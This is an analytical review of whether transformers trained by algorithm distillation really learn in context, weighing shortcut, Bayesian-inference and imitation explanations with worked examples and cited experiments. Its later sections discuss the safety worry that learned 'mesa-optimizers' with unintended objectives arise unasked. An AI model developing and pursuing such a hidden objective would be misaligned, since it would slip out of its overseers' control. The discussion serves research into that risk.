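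Watermaze seems the hardest case to explain with a simple rule because the agent sees pictures instead of coordinates and the platform can be anywhere. When a commenter raised this objection, Marks replied that, judging from the paper's curves, the context probably covered only one or two episodes, and that a model can do well by returning to where the last successful episode ended. Each episode starts in the middle of the arena, so if the agent also faces the same way each time, it could get most of the way by repeating its last successful moves, using the patterns on the walls to correct small errors. The transformer could have learned to recognize places from pictures entirely in training, so it would still need to learn only a single location during the test.

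The results with half-trained prompts fit Marks's rule less clearly. Under the rule, AD should play well sooner when the prompt shows a better agent, because that agent's record is more likely to include a visit to the goal, and AD did improve sooner with better prompts. But the rule treats all records containing a reward alike, so AD should play almost perfectly right after any of them, whether the agent reached the goal once or in every episode. If AD took longer after the weaker of two such records, it was using the agent's skill level as well as the goal's position. The averages can't settle this because they combine prompts with and without a reward.

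The shortcut explains the reversed bandit least well, and Marks does not discuss that task. A bandit has no places to return to, so the nearest equivalent is "pull the arm that gave a reward last time, otherwise try another". This works perfectly if one arm always gives a reward and the others never do. If every arm gives a reward some of the time, a single reward is weak evidence that an arm is good, and the rule will keep switching between good and mediocre arms. UCB avoids this by averaging each arm's rewards, and AD did nearly as well as UCB, so its transformer probably keeps some kind of running tally. But UCB is only a few lines long, so in the bandit there is little difference between a simple rule and the complete learning algorithm.

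### Training data with no learner in them

If the shortcut is enough for these rooms, a model should be able to learn it from records that contain no reinforcement learning. Zisman and colleagues' noise experiments confirm this, and two other experiments in the same paper give a better idea of what the model learned.

In one experiment, Zisman and colleagues capped the demonstrator's performance in Dark Key-to-Door at 50%, 30% or 15% of the maximum. At 50%, the model learned to find both the key and the door. At 30%, the demonstrator seldom reached the door. The model outperformed it but also had trouble with the door. At 15%, the model failed to learn effectively. Zisman and colleagues conclude that the data must contain enough examples of each subgoal. We would expect this if the model learns particular behaviours for keys and doors. A model that had learned to pursue rewards in general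 should need fewer examples of the door, although a shortage of data would hold back either kind of model.

The second experiment is harder to reconcile with the bare rule. Zisman and colleagues changed only how quickly the noise faded, keeping the amount of data and the demonstrator's final skill the same.

| Episodes over which the noise faded | Result in Dark Key-to-Door |
|---|---|
| 200 | Better than the demonstrator |
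| 2,000 | Largest improvement |
| 4,000 and 10,000 | Smaller improvement again |

A fast schedule may show too little exploration, while a slow one may hide the improvement, particularly when the context is short. If the model only had to learn that rewards mark the place to go, the slow schedules should have worked well, because they contain many rewards followed by return visits. But the demonstrator's skill hardly changes within a few episodes of a slow schedule, and a model trained on such windows may learn to continue at the level it sees, as ED did. So the trend in the data seems to matter. It does not have to come from a learner, but the model apparently uses it for more than locating the goal.

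Kwon and colleagues came even closer to testing Marks's idea directly, though they didn't present their work as a test of it. Their hand-written teacher in the grid world follows Marks's rule, adapted to avoid obstacles. The teacher sees only what the student will see (observations, rewards, costs and the boundaries between episodes), so the student can in principle copy it exactly. On new tasks, the student's returns rose over 50 episodes while its costs fell. A distilled shortcut therefore produces a curve of this shape, so the curve can't count as evidence for anything more elaborate.

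The same approach did well on tasks where real learning histories had not. Earlier models, trained on the records of a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, rarely reached the goal in a task with a simulated car, and their returns stayed negative in two running tasks. With hand-written teachers, Kwon and colleagues' version of AD reached the car's goal in 49% of its final episodes and averaged returns of 207 and 351 in the running tasks. The two sets of models differ in several other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. The result is still some evidence against the view that AD works because its data come from a real learner.

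### How new the test goals are

Laskin and colleagues argue that AD is not just memorizing, because it succeeds on goals it was not trained on. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* explains why this is weaker evidence than it seems. If a room is tiled like a chessboard, with training goals on the black squares and test goals on the white ones, every test goal is new but has training goals on all sides. A model can reach it by blending what it learned about the neighbouring goals.

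The paper therefore uses a stricter test. In training, the chance that a square holds an obstacle or a goal falls exponentially with its distance from the centre, but in testing it grows exponentially. AD trained on real learning histories still adapted in the grid world, though more slowly and less fully than the paper's own method, while the version trained on noise-made records failed. However, Kwon and colleagues' students also had central goals in training and goals near the edge in testing, and they adapted with no learner in their data, so real learners may not be necessary. Perhaps the noise-made records lacked a search that responds to what the agent has found so far, which a hand-written rule can provide as well as a learning algorithm can.

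Passing this test does not refute the shortcut either, because the rule "go back to the square that gave a reward" works as well at the edge as in the middle, provided the agent wanders far enough to find the square.

Researchers have been slow to move on from tasks of this sort. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) still describes Dark Room as a standard benchmark for in-context learning. Its version is a ten-by-ten room with 80 goals for training, 20 for testing and episodes of 100 steps. An agent can visit every square in 99 moves, so a single episode of systematic search would find any goal. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses no learning histories in Dark Room. It produces its training data by choosing either an optimal or a random action at each step.

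### A built-in lookup

In their later paper, Zisman and colleagues added a pattern-matching layer that built part of a shortcut into the transformer. The layer finds earlier points in the context where the last n items were the same as they are now, and passes on what came next. With n = 1 and matching on the agent's position, this amounts to looking up what happened the last time the agent was on the same square.

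With this layer, a model trained on 128 goals in the key-and-door room did about as well as ordinary AD trained on 512. This is the most direct comparison in the paper. The paper also reports a 27-fold saving in data, but that compares 7.5 million recorded steps with an estimated 204.8 million for the original AD experiment, which used a different source algorithm. In Dark Room, the model with the layer reached the optimum with only 20 training goals, while ordinary AD did not. With 1,000 histories, it also took only about 20 random choices of training settings to find a good model, compared with more than 400 for ordinary AD.

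In a three-dimensional version of Dark Room, Zisman and colleagues compared patterns of up to one, two and three items, which scored 0.74, 0.71 and 0.76. Longer patterns gave no clear advantage, so looking up single positions gave the model nearly all the benefit. When they shuffled the matches so that the layer pointed to the wrong places, the model scored 0.51, compared with 0.52 for a model without the layer, so the gain came from the correct matches rather than from simply adding a component.

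A very simple memory lookup helps a lot in these rooms, as Marks's account would lead us to expect. The result doesn't establish that Laskin and colleagues' transformer built such a lookup by itself. A lookup also isn't enough to solve the task. Neither model generalized with only 10 training goals, so the transformer still had to learn from many examples how to use the matches. And because a lookup returns whatever happened last time, including the detours, the model needs some other way to select which memories to follow.

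### How far in-context learning could go

In the comments, Marks predicts more broadly that, because the context is limited, the capabilities added by in-context reinforcement learning will be "a rounding error" next to those from ordinary training. He argues that a few episodes are enough for Dark Room but "totally insufficient" for a large environment with random outcomes, because an agent there has to see the same situation many times to estimate what usually follows, and the earlier observations will have dropped out of the context by then. He says he would have predicted the AD results, and that little can be learned from them about in-context reinforcement learning in general because the tasks seem chosen to be solvable with a small context.

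When someone later asked whether the growth of context windows had changed his mind, he said it had not, because spending on training had also grown a great deal. He thought computation at inference time might matter a lot, citing OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as an example, but he did not expect anything resembling in-context reinforcement learning to be an especially efficient way to use that computation.

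Later experiments bear on the memory part of this argument. Ma and colleagues built a version of AD that compresses older experience into a memory and carries it forward, so the model can use a shorter context. It got higher rewards than ordinary AD in both Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door. It also cut the computation per action by more than 80% in most environments, but by only 58% in Dark Key-to-Door, where they say sparse rewards make useful information hard to preserve.

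A model can therefore succeed despite a hard limit on context length. But these rooms require little memory, because storing the position of one square out of 81 takes fewer than seven bits, and storing the positions of both a key and a door takes about 13. The kind of random environment Marks has in mind would require the model to store estimates for a great many situations.

When *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tested different context lengths, AD did worse with longer contexts, while the paper's own method, which trains directly on reward, did better. The paper suggests that assigning credit over long stretches is harder to learn from a fixed set of recordings. It also cites a 2026 study by Song and co-authors in which large language models kept improving at tasks when their context included earlier attempts and the rewards for them. So improvement from reward in context is not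 confined to small grids, though its share of overall capability remains unclear.

### Whether the rule is already a learning algorithm

The best reply to Marks accepts his rule but questions why it should not count as an optimizer. An agent that follows the rule explores, remembers what earned reward and uses that memory to do better next time, if only on a small scale. It does this for goals it has never trained on and with no change to its weights. A more sophisticated learner could not do any better in Dark Room after the first reward, so the simplicity of the behaviour may reflect the room more than the transformer. One commenter made a milder version of this point, that the results may have a simple explanation and some algorithm distillation may also be happening.

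Marks could agree with nearly all of this, and he doesn't deny that AD's returns rise in context. He claims that whatever produces the rise is useful only for repeatedly going to one fixed position in a grid. He says he would change his mind if a model trained on Dark Room could learn a really different task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. So the disagreement is over how specific to one kind of task a procedure can be and still count as a general learner.

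His rule assumes that a reward marks a place, that the place will not move, and that one reward is conclusive. A3C assumes none of this, which is one reason it needs so many episodes. These assumptions make the rule fast, but they would make it useless in a task where rewards are noisy or depend on a long series of choices. Laskin and colleagues' grid rooms never tested a model on such a task. Their bandit may have, depending on how reliably its arms gave rewards, and it is also the experiment in which AD looks most like the algorithm it was trained to copy.

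## The case that it infers the task by Bayesian reasoning

Marks's rule works because it assumes a lot about the tasks. A Bayesian would call these assumptions part of a prior, a probability distribution over the tasks that might come up. Each observation updates the prior to a posterior, which gives more weight to the tasks that fit the observation. On this reading, the transformer learned during training which tasks occur and how source agents behave on them. At test time, it infers its situation from its context and does what a source agent would do there.

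This reading has firmer theoretical support than the first two because it follows almost directly from the training loss. But the derivation assumes an ideal predictor, and it concerns the source algorithm's next action, which may not be the best one.

### What the training loss rewards

Ma and colleagues show that the AD loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies P(a | x) of the source's actions in each context x. If source agents go left 70% of the time and right 30%, a model that predicts these percentages has an average loss of 0.61 per step. The loss is 0.69 for a model that predicts 50% for each, and 0.76 for one that predicts 90% for left.

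These frequencies mix together many situations. Write τ for the task and k for whatever else the context leaves out about the source agent, mainly how far its training has gone. The laws of probability then give

P(a | x) = Σ_τ Σ_k P(τ, k | x) · P(a | x, τ, k)

The last factor is the probability that a source agent at stage k would take the action on task τ. The factor before it is the posterior probability of that task and stage given the context. So a model that minimizes the AD loss has to act as if it averaged the source agent's behavior over possible tasks and stages, weighting each combination by its posterior probability.

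The source agent's stage of learning matters as much as the task. Consider­ing a simple case, suppose the data contains two equally common stages, beginners who reach the goal in 20% of episodes and experts who reach it in 90%. After seeing one successful episode, the ideal predictor assigns probability 9/11 to "expert" and expects success in the next episode with probability 0.77. After a failure, it assigns 1/9 to "expert" and expects success with probability 0.28. In this example, the loss leads to Marks's refinement, in which the model plays worse when its context looks like a beginner's. If source agents also improve a little between episodes, the predictor expects slightly better performance in the next episode than it estimates for the current one, which would explain why AD improves at the same pace as the agents in its training data.

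The general argument is older than AD. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derived it for networks with memory that train on sequences from many different sources. Each sequence comes from a randomly sampled source, and the network is penalized for bad predictions but isn't told which source it faces. To predict well, it must use past observations to narrow down the source. Bayes's rule doesn't have to be programmed in, because it follows from how the data are sampled. Their simplest example is a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely before the first toss, the correct probability of heads after n_H heads in n tosses is (n_H + 1)/(n + 2), so the network needs to remember only two counts. They trained a small recurrent network on such tosses and plotted its memory states, which formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts.

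In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the claim on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, all simple enough for them to calculate the ideal Bayesian solution. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like that solution. The researchers trained the bandit agents on reward, however, so those results bear on RL² more than on AD. Similarly, Xie and co-authors argued in 2021 that if a language model's training text comes from a mixture of hidden sources, a model that predicts well will infer from the prompt which source it is reading.

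### When the task drops out of the average

If the source chooses from the visible history alone, as UCB nearly does, P(a | x, τ, k) is the same for every τ and k, so the average over tasks equals the source's own rule. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) gives this as the ideal result of AD, assuming that the source chooses from the visible history and that the transformer sees all of it.

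An ideal AD model in the bandit experiment should therefore ignore what it could have learned about which arms tend to give rewards. AD's success on the reversed bandit fits this prediction, because a model that inferred the likely task and acted on it would have started with the odd arms.

In the dark rooms, the transformer's input contains at most a few recent episodes and none of the source agents' weights, so the ideal predictor needs a posterior over the task and the source agent's stage of learning.

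On the Bayesian account, AD infers how good the player is as well as where the goal is. Lee and colleagues gave AD and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) a record of random play in a ten-by-ten Dark Room with new goals. The random play earned an average total reward of only 1.1. DPT, which trains on optimal actions, earned 61.5 and went straight to the goal whenever the record contained a visit to it. AD did worse. Both models could have worked out the goal equally well from the record, but AD also has to infer that it is continuing a poor player's history, in which the next episode is likely to be only a little better.

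### Two worked examples

Before the first step in a nine-by-nine Dark Room, each of the 81 squares has probability 1/81 of being the goal. A visit without a reward rules a square out, so after 40 squares without a reward, the other 41 each have probability 1/41, or about 2.4%. Once a square gives a reward, its probability of being the goal is 1. From then on, Bayesian inference and the shortcut lead to the same behaviour, so data from after the first reward can't distinguish them.

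Posterior sampling and Bayes-optimal play can differ before the first reward. Posterior sampling draws one hypothesis from the posterior, acts as if it were true, and draws again in the next episode. In Dark Room, it picks a square that it has not ruled out, walks there by a shortest path and waits. The farthest squares are eight moves away, so it can check at most eight new squares per episode and needs at least ten episodes to check all 80 besides the start. A Bayes-optimal player plans its exploration to maximize expected reward, so it would waste fewer steps and could cover the room in about four episodes. AD's average return kept rising long after four episodes, so AD is not Bayes-optimal in this sense. It may still resemble posterior sampling with limited memory. A context of two episodes can record at most 40 different squares, so the model loses track of the first squares it ruled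 out as it rules out new ones.

A bandit with noisy rewards separates the candidates better. Suppose there are two arms, and every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each. The first arm has paid three times in four pulls, and the second has paid once in one pull. The posterior mean of an arm with w wins in n pulls is (w + 1)/(n + 2), which is 4/6 for the first and 2/3 for the second, so the two are equal. The posteriors have different shapes, though, because more pulls leave less uncertainty. If the first arm's payout rate is p, the chance that the second arm's rate is lower is p², and the average of p² over the first arm's posterior is

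(4 · 5)/(6 · 7) = 20/42 ≈ 0.48

Posterior sampling therefore picks the first arm 48% of the time and the second 52%. UCB always picks the second, which has both the higher average payout and the larger bonus for uncertainty.

Neither posterior sampling nor UCB depends on the order of the pulls, but many ordinary learning rules do. For example, suppose a learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for the first arm and moves it halfway towards each new result. Three wins followed by a loss leave the estimate at 0.47, while a loss followed by three wins leaves it at 0.91. Reordering a model's context therefore tests whether it could be a posterior sampler, although a model that passes might equally be running UCB.

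### A model that treats its own actions as evidence

The posterior P(τ, k | x) depends on everything in the context, including the actions. Using the actions as evidence about the task is correct in training. If a recorded agent walks purposefully to one corner, the goal is probably there, because the agent's weights may reflect experience that has dropped out of the context window. At test time, the model generates the actions itself, with no information about the task beyond what is in its context. If it still interprets actions as it did in training, it will treat its own guesses as evidence from a better-informed agent.

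*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of this expert has to choose without knowing, so it picks each box half the time. After it picks, the correct probability of a prize is still one half, but the model predicts a prize with certainty because the chosen box always held the prize in its data.

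They then tried a bandit with five arms. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. When a model pulls arm 3 and gets no reward, that result should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third. But an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best, so a model that treats its own pull as an expert's doubles those odds instead. In one of their sample runs, the model pulled the wrong arm 19 times out of 20, even though that arm gave a reward only five times. When they treated the model's actions as interventions, meaning choices that carry no information about the task, all three sample runs moved towards the best arm.

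Ortega and colleagues' analysis predates AD but indicates when AD should have this problem. An action is evidence about the task only if the source had information that is missing from the context. A source like UCB uses only the information in the context, so its actions add none and the problem disappears. The 100 actors in the dark rooms shared a network, so one actor could head for a square where another had found the reward. The demonstrator in Zisman and colleagues' noise experiments was given the goal, so the risk is greatest there. Their model still found new goals, probably because it soon sees evidence against a wrong guess in these rooms. Ortega and colleagues note that the effect is small when observations are informative enough.

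The same mistake may even help when the model is inferring the stage of training. If an AD model plays a good episode by luck, it will infer that the source agent is skilled and then play like a skilled agent. This could partly explain why it improves, though nobody seems to have tested it.

Lee and colleagues found evidence that trained models do use actions in this way. They trained one version of DPT on bandit records with extra pulls of the best arm, so that a frequently pulled arm was more likely to be good. That version resembled a cautious algorithm that prefers well-tested arms, while the ordinary version still resembled posterior sampling.

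One remedy is to let the model act during training and show it what an expert would have done in the same position. Ortega and colleagues describe getting the same result from recordings alone as an open problem. AD trains only on recordings, so it depends on a source with little private knowledge or on tasks that correct mistakes quickly.

### What the theorems guarantee

Lee and colleagues prove that an idealized DPT is exactly equivalent to posterior sampling. On any task, given the same data, the two methods produce each possible sequence of states and actions with the same probability. The proof assumes that the trained model perfectly matches the conditional probabilities of the training distribution for every input. It also assumes compliant training data, meaning that the recorded actions depended only on the visible history, not on private knowledge of the task.

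For tasks with more than one step, the proof also requires a change to the training. The model's input must include the states it has visited in the current episode and the actions it took there, labelled as if they were optimal. This self-delusion is useful because a posterior sampler has to stick to one hypothesis for a whole episode, and a model that treats its earlier steps towards a corner as optimal will keep going to that corner. Without this record, it might sample a new goal at every step. Lee and colleagues' experiments used the simpler training, so outside bandits the theorem applies to a slightly different model from the one they tested.

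The theorem also explains how a model can do better than its training data. Lee and colleagues used bandits whose payouts all depended on a few shared numbers, but generated the training records with a version of posterior sampling that treated every arm separately. DPT learned to exploit the shared structure and nearly matched an algorithm that had it built in. A Bayesian with the right prior would do the same. But the accompanying guarantee for multi-step tasks requires that each task be at most C times as likely in testing as in training, for some finite C. It therefore doesn't cover goals that have zero probability in the training distribution.

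Lin and colleagues cover AD and DPT in one framework. An algorithm collects the records, an expert supplies the target actions, and the transformer learns the expert's average behaviour given what is visible. In DPT the expert knows the optimal action, and averaging over what is hidden gives posterior sampling. In AD the expert is the algorithm that collected the data, so the result is a copy of it. They also bound the error for a finite number n of training histories, each T steps long. With rewards between −1 and 1, the total reward of an AD model differs from its source's by at most

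c · T² · (√(log(N · T/δ)/n) + √ε)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here c is a constant, N measures how many distinguishable models the transformer could represent, and ε measures how far the best of them is from the source. The bound tends to zero with enough data and a flexible enough model, but it is very loose. For 2,000 histories of 1,000 steps, T²/√n alone is about 22,000, while an agent that earns at most 1 per step cannot collect more than 1,000. The theorem supports the direction of the argument, but it gives no useful guarantee for an experiment of the size that Laskin and colleagues ran.

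### Which prior?

A strict Bayesian would use the training tasks as its prior, which makes it hard to explain under this reading how a model finds new goals. If the prior covers only the training goals in Dark Room, a new goal has probability zero, and no evidence can raise it. Zisman and colleagues' model found new goals anyway, so it must have behaved as if its prior covered more than the training goals.

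In 2023, Raventós and co-authors trained transformers to predict the next output of a linear function from a few noisy examples, and varied how many different functions appeared in training. Transformers trained on few functions acted like a Bayesian whose prior contained only those functions, and they did badly on new ones. Above a certain number of functions, the transformers did something close to ridge regression, which is the right method for a prior over all the functions that could have appeared. They did well on new functions because they departed from the Bayesian answer for the functions they were actually trained on.

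Laskin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Dark Key-to-Door, where in-context learning appeared only with enough training tasks. Nobody has shown that the cause is the same. The grid makes it easy for the network to treat neighbouring squares alike, and this may matter more than the number of tasks.

Later work treats the switch as a trade-off. In 2025, Wurgaft and co-authors modelled the transformer as a weighted mixture of two predictors, one that memorizes the training tasks and one that generalizes. Each predictor's weight depends on how well it fits the data and how complex it is. Under this account, a network may generalize early in training and later shift back towards memorizing, and the shift takes longer when there are more tasks. This may be one reason AD's in-context learning sometimes emerges and then fades, as Zisman and colleagues report, although Wurgaft and co-authors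 did not study AD. Also in 2025, Wakayama and Suzuki proved a bound on how far a simplified transformer trained on finite data can fall short of the Bayesian predictor.

If the prior can be anything, the Bayesian reading might fit any result. The claim that the network has "some prior" is informative only if some behaviour would be inconsistent with every prior.

### Testing trained models

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) derived two conditions of this kind in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* They count a model as a posterior sampler if some prior and some fixed rule for acting on each hypothesis reproduce its action probabilities. The definition concerns only behaviour, so the model need not store a posterior.

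One condition is sufficient-statistic invariance. In the two-armed example, the numbers of wins and pulls are a sufficient statistic, meaning they contain all the information in the data about the payout rates. Two contexts with the same counts must therefore lead to the same action probabilities. Chen and colleagues tested this by sorting the pulls in a context from lowest reward to highest. Where rewards were continuous, they also replaced each arm's rewards with new numbers that had the same average.

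The other condition is the martingale property, which means that a Bayesian cannot expect future evidence to move its opinion in a known direction. If it now gives an arm probability 0.3 and generates many continuations, its later probabilities for that arm must average 0.3. If they averaged 0.5, its current probability should have been 0.5 already. Testing this requires the model to generate rewards as well as actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants of DPT with an extra output for rewards. DPT′ predicts the optimal action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in a record of Thompson sampling (posterior sampling in bandits), so its training is close to AD's.

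The experiments used small four-layer transformers trained on three kinds of bandit: five arms with normally distributed rewards, five arms that either give a reward or don't, and ten arms whose rewards depend on two shared numbers. Each invariance test compared action probabilities before and after the change in 5,000 new bandits. Each martingale test generated 5,000 continuations from a single context.

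| Model | Invariance tests | Martingale tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | Failed all | Not possible, as it predicts no rewards |
| DPT′ | Failed all | Failed all |
| GDPT | Failed all | Failed all but two |

The failures had little to do with how well the models played. On the bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT's losses closely followed Thompson sampling's, but the two gave different action probabilities on the same recorded data. A model can therefore score well without being a posterior sampler. Chen and colleagues also altered DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the pulls could not affect them. Sorting the pulls then made no difference, but both models still failed when the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

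The size of the departures is harder to judge because Chen and colleagues report p-values, many below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but show the sizes of the differences only in plots. With 5,000 pairs, a tiny p-value does not require a large effect. In their test for five arms, a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ corresponds to an average shift of about 0.3 standard deviations of the differences. If a typical difference is one percentage point, the average shift is a fraction of a point. So the models are not exact posterior samplers, but we can't tell from the p-values whether they are good approximations.

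The altered contexts are also unlike anything in training. A run of 500 pulls with steadily rising rewards would practically never occur by chance, and the replacement rewards vary by about 0.58 around each arm's average, compared with 0.3 in the training data. The loss barely constrains a model in such contexts, so a network could be nearly Bayesian on ordinary data and fail on the altered ones. That failure to generalize would still count against the claim that the network has learned the Bayesian rule itself.

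The martingale tests avoid this problem, but they may be biased against DPT′ because it was trained to predict the reward of the best arm. Before any pulls, the best of five arms with average payouts drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is expected to pay 5/6, while an arm picked at random is expected to pay 1/2. When DPT′ simulates its first pull, it picks an arm roughly at random but generates a reward as if that arm were the best. Even a perfectly trained DPT′ would therefore become more confident in whichever arm it picked, and fail the tests. GDPT was trained on the rewards that actually followed each pull, so it does not have this flaw and its failures are more informative. It also failed less consistently than DPT′, passing two tests with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

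GDPT's failures are also the most relevant to AD. Its source was a posterior sampler, so a perfect copy would have passed every test. An AD model with a different source might fail because it copied that source accurately. For example, UCB begins by trying each arm in turn, so it can be certain to pull one arm now and another next, which violates the martingale property. A perfect imitation of UCB would violate it too, while still minimizing the AD loss. Chen and colleagues did not test AD itself, or any task in which actions change the state, and they name such tasks as a direction for further work.

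In a similar test in 2024, Falck and co-authors found that the large language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral violated the martingale property on synthetic data. Departures from Bayesian reasoning are therefore not limited to small networks trained on bandits.

### Behaviour and computation

Even if a model passed all of these tests, it would still be unclear how it computed its actions. In a two-armed bandit with 20 pulls, a table with one entry for every combination of wins and losses reproduces the Bayes-optimal player exactly. A program that plans ahead through all possible outcomes gives the same actions, but only this program searches in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. The planning could have happened during training, leaving the network with just the answers. Ortega and colleagues meant this in 2019 when they described the Bayesian update as "amortized".

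Mikulik and colleagues compared the memory states of the trained agent and the ideal Bayesian agent to learn more about the computation. They trained one small network to translate the ideal agent's states into the trained agent's and another to translate back, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. The outputs largely matched, which suggests that the trained agent kept track of the same quantities. In the bandit tasks, however, the states of an untrained network often matched about as well. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that even random recurrent connections retain enough of the past for a flexible translator to recover the counts. Where the match is real, it shows what the network remembers about past pulls, which is compatible with either the table or the planner.

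Failing the tests doesn't show that a network is searching, either. The learner that moves its estimate halfway towards each result never compares plans, yet it fails the sorting test because it gives recent rewards more weight. A network that counts wins imprecisely, or falls back on the shortcut when its context is unfamiliar, would also fail. Telling these cases apart requires examining what the layers compute between the context and the action.

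## The case that imitating a learner says little about optimizers arising unasked

Laskin and colleagues trained the transformer on recordings of agents that were learning. When their paper came out in 2022, some readers on the forum LessWrong thought this limited what the paper could show about unplanned optimizers. One of them took it as more evidence that generative models, meaning models trained to reproduce their data, can contain agents. A model trained to imitate agents, including agents that learn, can come to behave like them. But the reader saw no new evidence that a model trained just to generate, or to be a useful tool, will suddenly develop an agent inside it.

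A commenter under *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* argued that generative models should be able to simulate a crude reinforcement learning algorithm, because they are fairly good at simulating agents and some of what agents do is optimization. The commenter would hardly have changed their mind even if AD had clearly produced a good algorithm.

AD shows that a small transformer trained only to predict actions can pick up something that works like a learner, which someone could have doubted beforehand. This gives some support to the opposing view in the 2022 discussion, that AD is a proof of concept for a powerful implicit mesa-optimizer and therefore evidence that current architectures could easily end up with the wrong objective. But a proof of concept shows only that something is possible, and the worry is about how often optimizers arise when nobody is trying to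 produce them.

AD's success is only weak evidence that networks trained for unrelated purposes tend to develop learned optimizers. Someone who gives that hypothesis a 20% chance might expect AD to work with probability 0.95 if it is true, and still 0.85 if it is false, because AD's training data are full of examples of learning. AD's success then raises the 20% to about 22%. A failure would have lowered it to about 8%, since a network that can't acquire a learner from thousands of examples is unlikely to acquire one by accident. These probabilities are made up, but success will raise the estimate only slightly whenever it is likely either way.

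Laskin and colleagues' control, expert distillation, is closer than algorithm distillation to a test of whether optimizers arise unasked. Its training data contained no learners, and the resulting model did not learn by trial and error. This was one small network trained on narrow data, so the result is little evidence about large models. Still, it fits the view that learners appear where they lower the training loss.

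### Recurrent networks that learned within an episode

The same argument had already come up over a result from 2016. Two groups independently trained recurrent networks with reinforcement learning on families of related tasks and found that the networks kept learning after their weights were frozen.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a network to maximize total reward over a trial, their term for several episodes on the same task. At each step the network received the current state, the last action, the reward and a flag that marked the end of an episode. They kept the network's memory between episodes and wiped it between trials.

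They compared the result with standard bandit algorithms, including the Gittins index, which scores each arm. Always pulling the highest-scoring arm is Bayes-optimal when rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon. The payout rates were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each figure is the average total reward over 1,000 bandits.

| Arms | Pulls | Random play | Gittins index (approximated) | RL² |
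|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² performed about as well as the Gittins index on the smaller bandit problems. On the largest one, its improvement over random play was about 88% of that achieved by Gittins. To investigate the gap, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate recorded runs of the Gittins method, and this network matched Gittins on new bandit problems. So the architecture could represent the better procedure, but training on reward had not produced it.

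This was small-scale algorithm distillation, six years before the AD paper. It is also good evidence for the imitation reading, because the network ended up with a better learning algorithm when it had one to copy than when it had to discover one.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, started with bandits that had only two arms. They trained a network with 48 memory units for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, then set the learning rate to zero and gave it 300 new bandits. It lost less reward than UCB or Thompson sampling, though more than the Gittins index. Without the reward in its input it played at chance level. (The published curves average the best five of 100 training settings. Wang and colleagues chose the five on half of the test episodes and plotted the other half, which avoids the worst selection effects but still shows the method at its best.)

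They also trained the network on bandits in which one arm's payout rate was always 1 minus the other's, so every pull gave information about both arms. The network learned to use this connection, although nobody had shown it an algorithm that did. UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling ignore the connection. In this respect, the 2016 results are better evidence than AD that training can produce a new learning procedure.

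Wang, Kurth-Nelson et al. (2018) later proposed that something similar happens in the brain. In their theory, the neurotransmitter dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, whose activity comes to implement a faster learning algorithm of its own. They name three conditions that together are sufficient for this: a recurrent network with access to past actions and rewards, reinforcement learning that adjusts its weights, and a series of related tasks.

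In one of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's simulations, the payout rates alternated between stable and volatile periods. The network, with its weights frozen, updated faster when the rates were volatile, as people do. Its learning rates were orders of magnitude above the 0.00005 used to train its weights. They take this as a concrete sign that the learned algorithm differs from the one that produced it. The comparison is rather loose because the network's learning rate measures how far a single reward moves its choices, while the training rate measures how far a gradient moves its weights. The adjustment to volatility is more convincing, because the training algorithm's rate was constant.

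Moeini and colleagues write that early networks of this kind did well only on tasks similar to those they had trained on. One hypothesis they report is that such a network identifies which training tasks the new task most resembles, then behaves as if the new task were one of them. They count the reversed bandit in the AD paper as the first remarkable case of in-context reinforcement learning outside the training distribution. But the transformer in that experiment was imitating UCB, which starts with no preference among arms. Imitation therefore explains generality most easily in this experiment, which is also the best evidence that AD learned something general.

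### The dispute of 2020

Adam Scholl told alignment researchers about this work in a 2020 forum post, after hearing an interview with Matthew Botvinick, who led neuroscience research at DeepMind. Botvinick recalled that his group had started with one learning algorithm and seen another emerge "out of thin air". Scholl called this a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization and wrote that the networks had become reinforcement learners without the researchers intending it. Because the three conditions are so general, he also took it as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce such systems.

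The published experiments don't fit that description, though it may be how the group first came across the effect. Wang and colleagues present their method as a way to train a recurrent network to implement its own reinforcement learning procedure. Duan and colleagues set out to optimize the agent's learning process. Both groups let training determine the details of the procedure, but they wanted a learner and built a training setup that rewards one.

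Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the result followed from basic reinforcement learning theory. When an agent can't observe everything that matters, its best policy depends on what it has seen so far, which in a bandit is the past rewards. A network trained on bandits that ends up near the best policy will therefore use past rewards to choose its next arm, which people will call learning.

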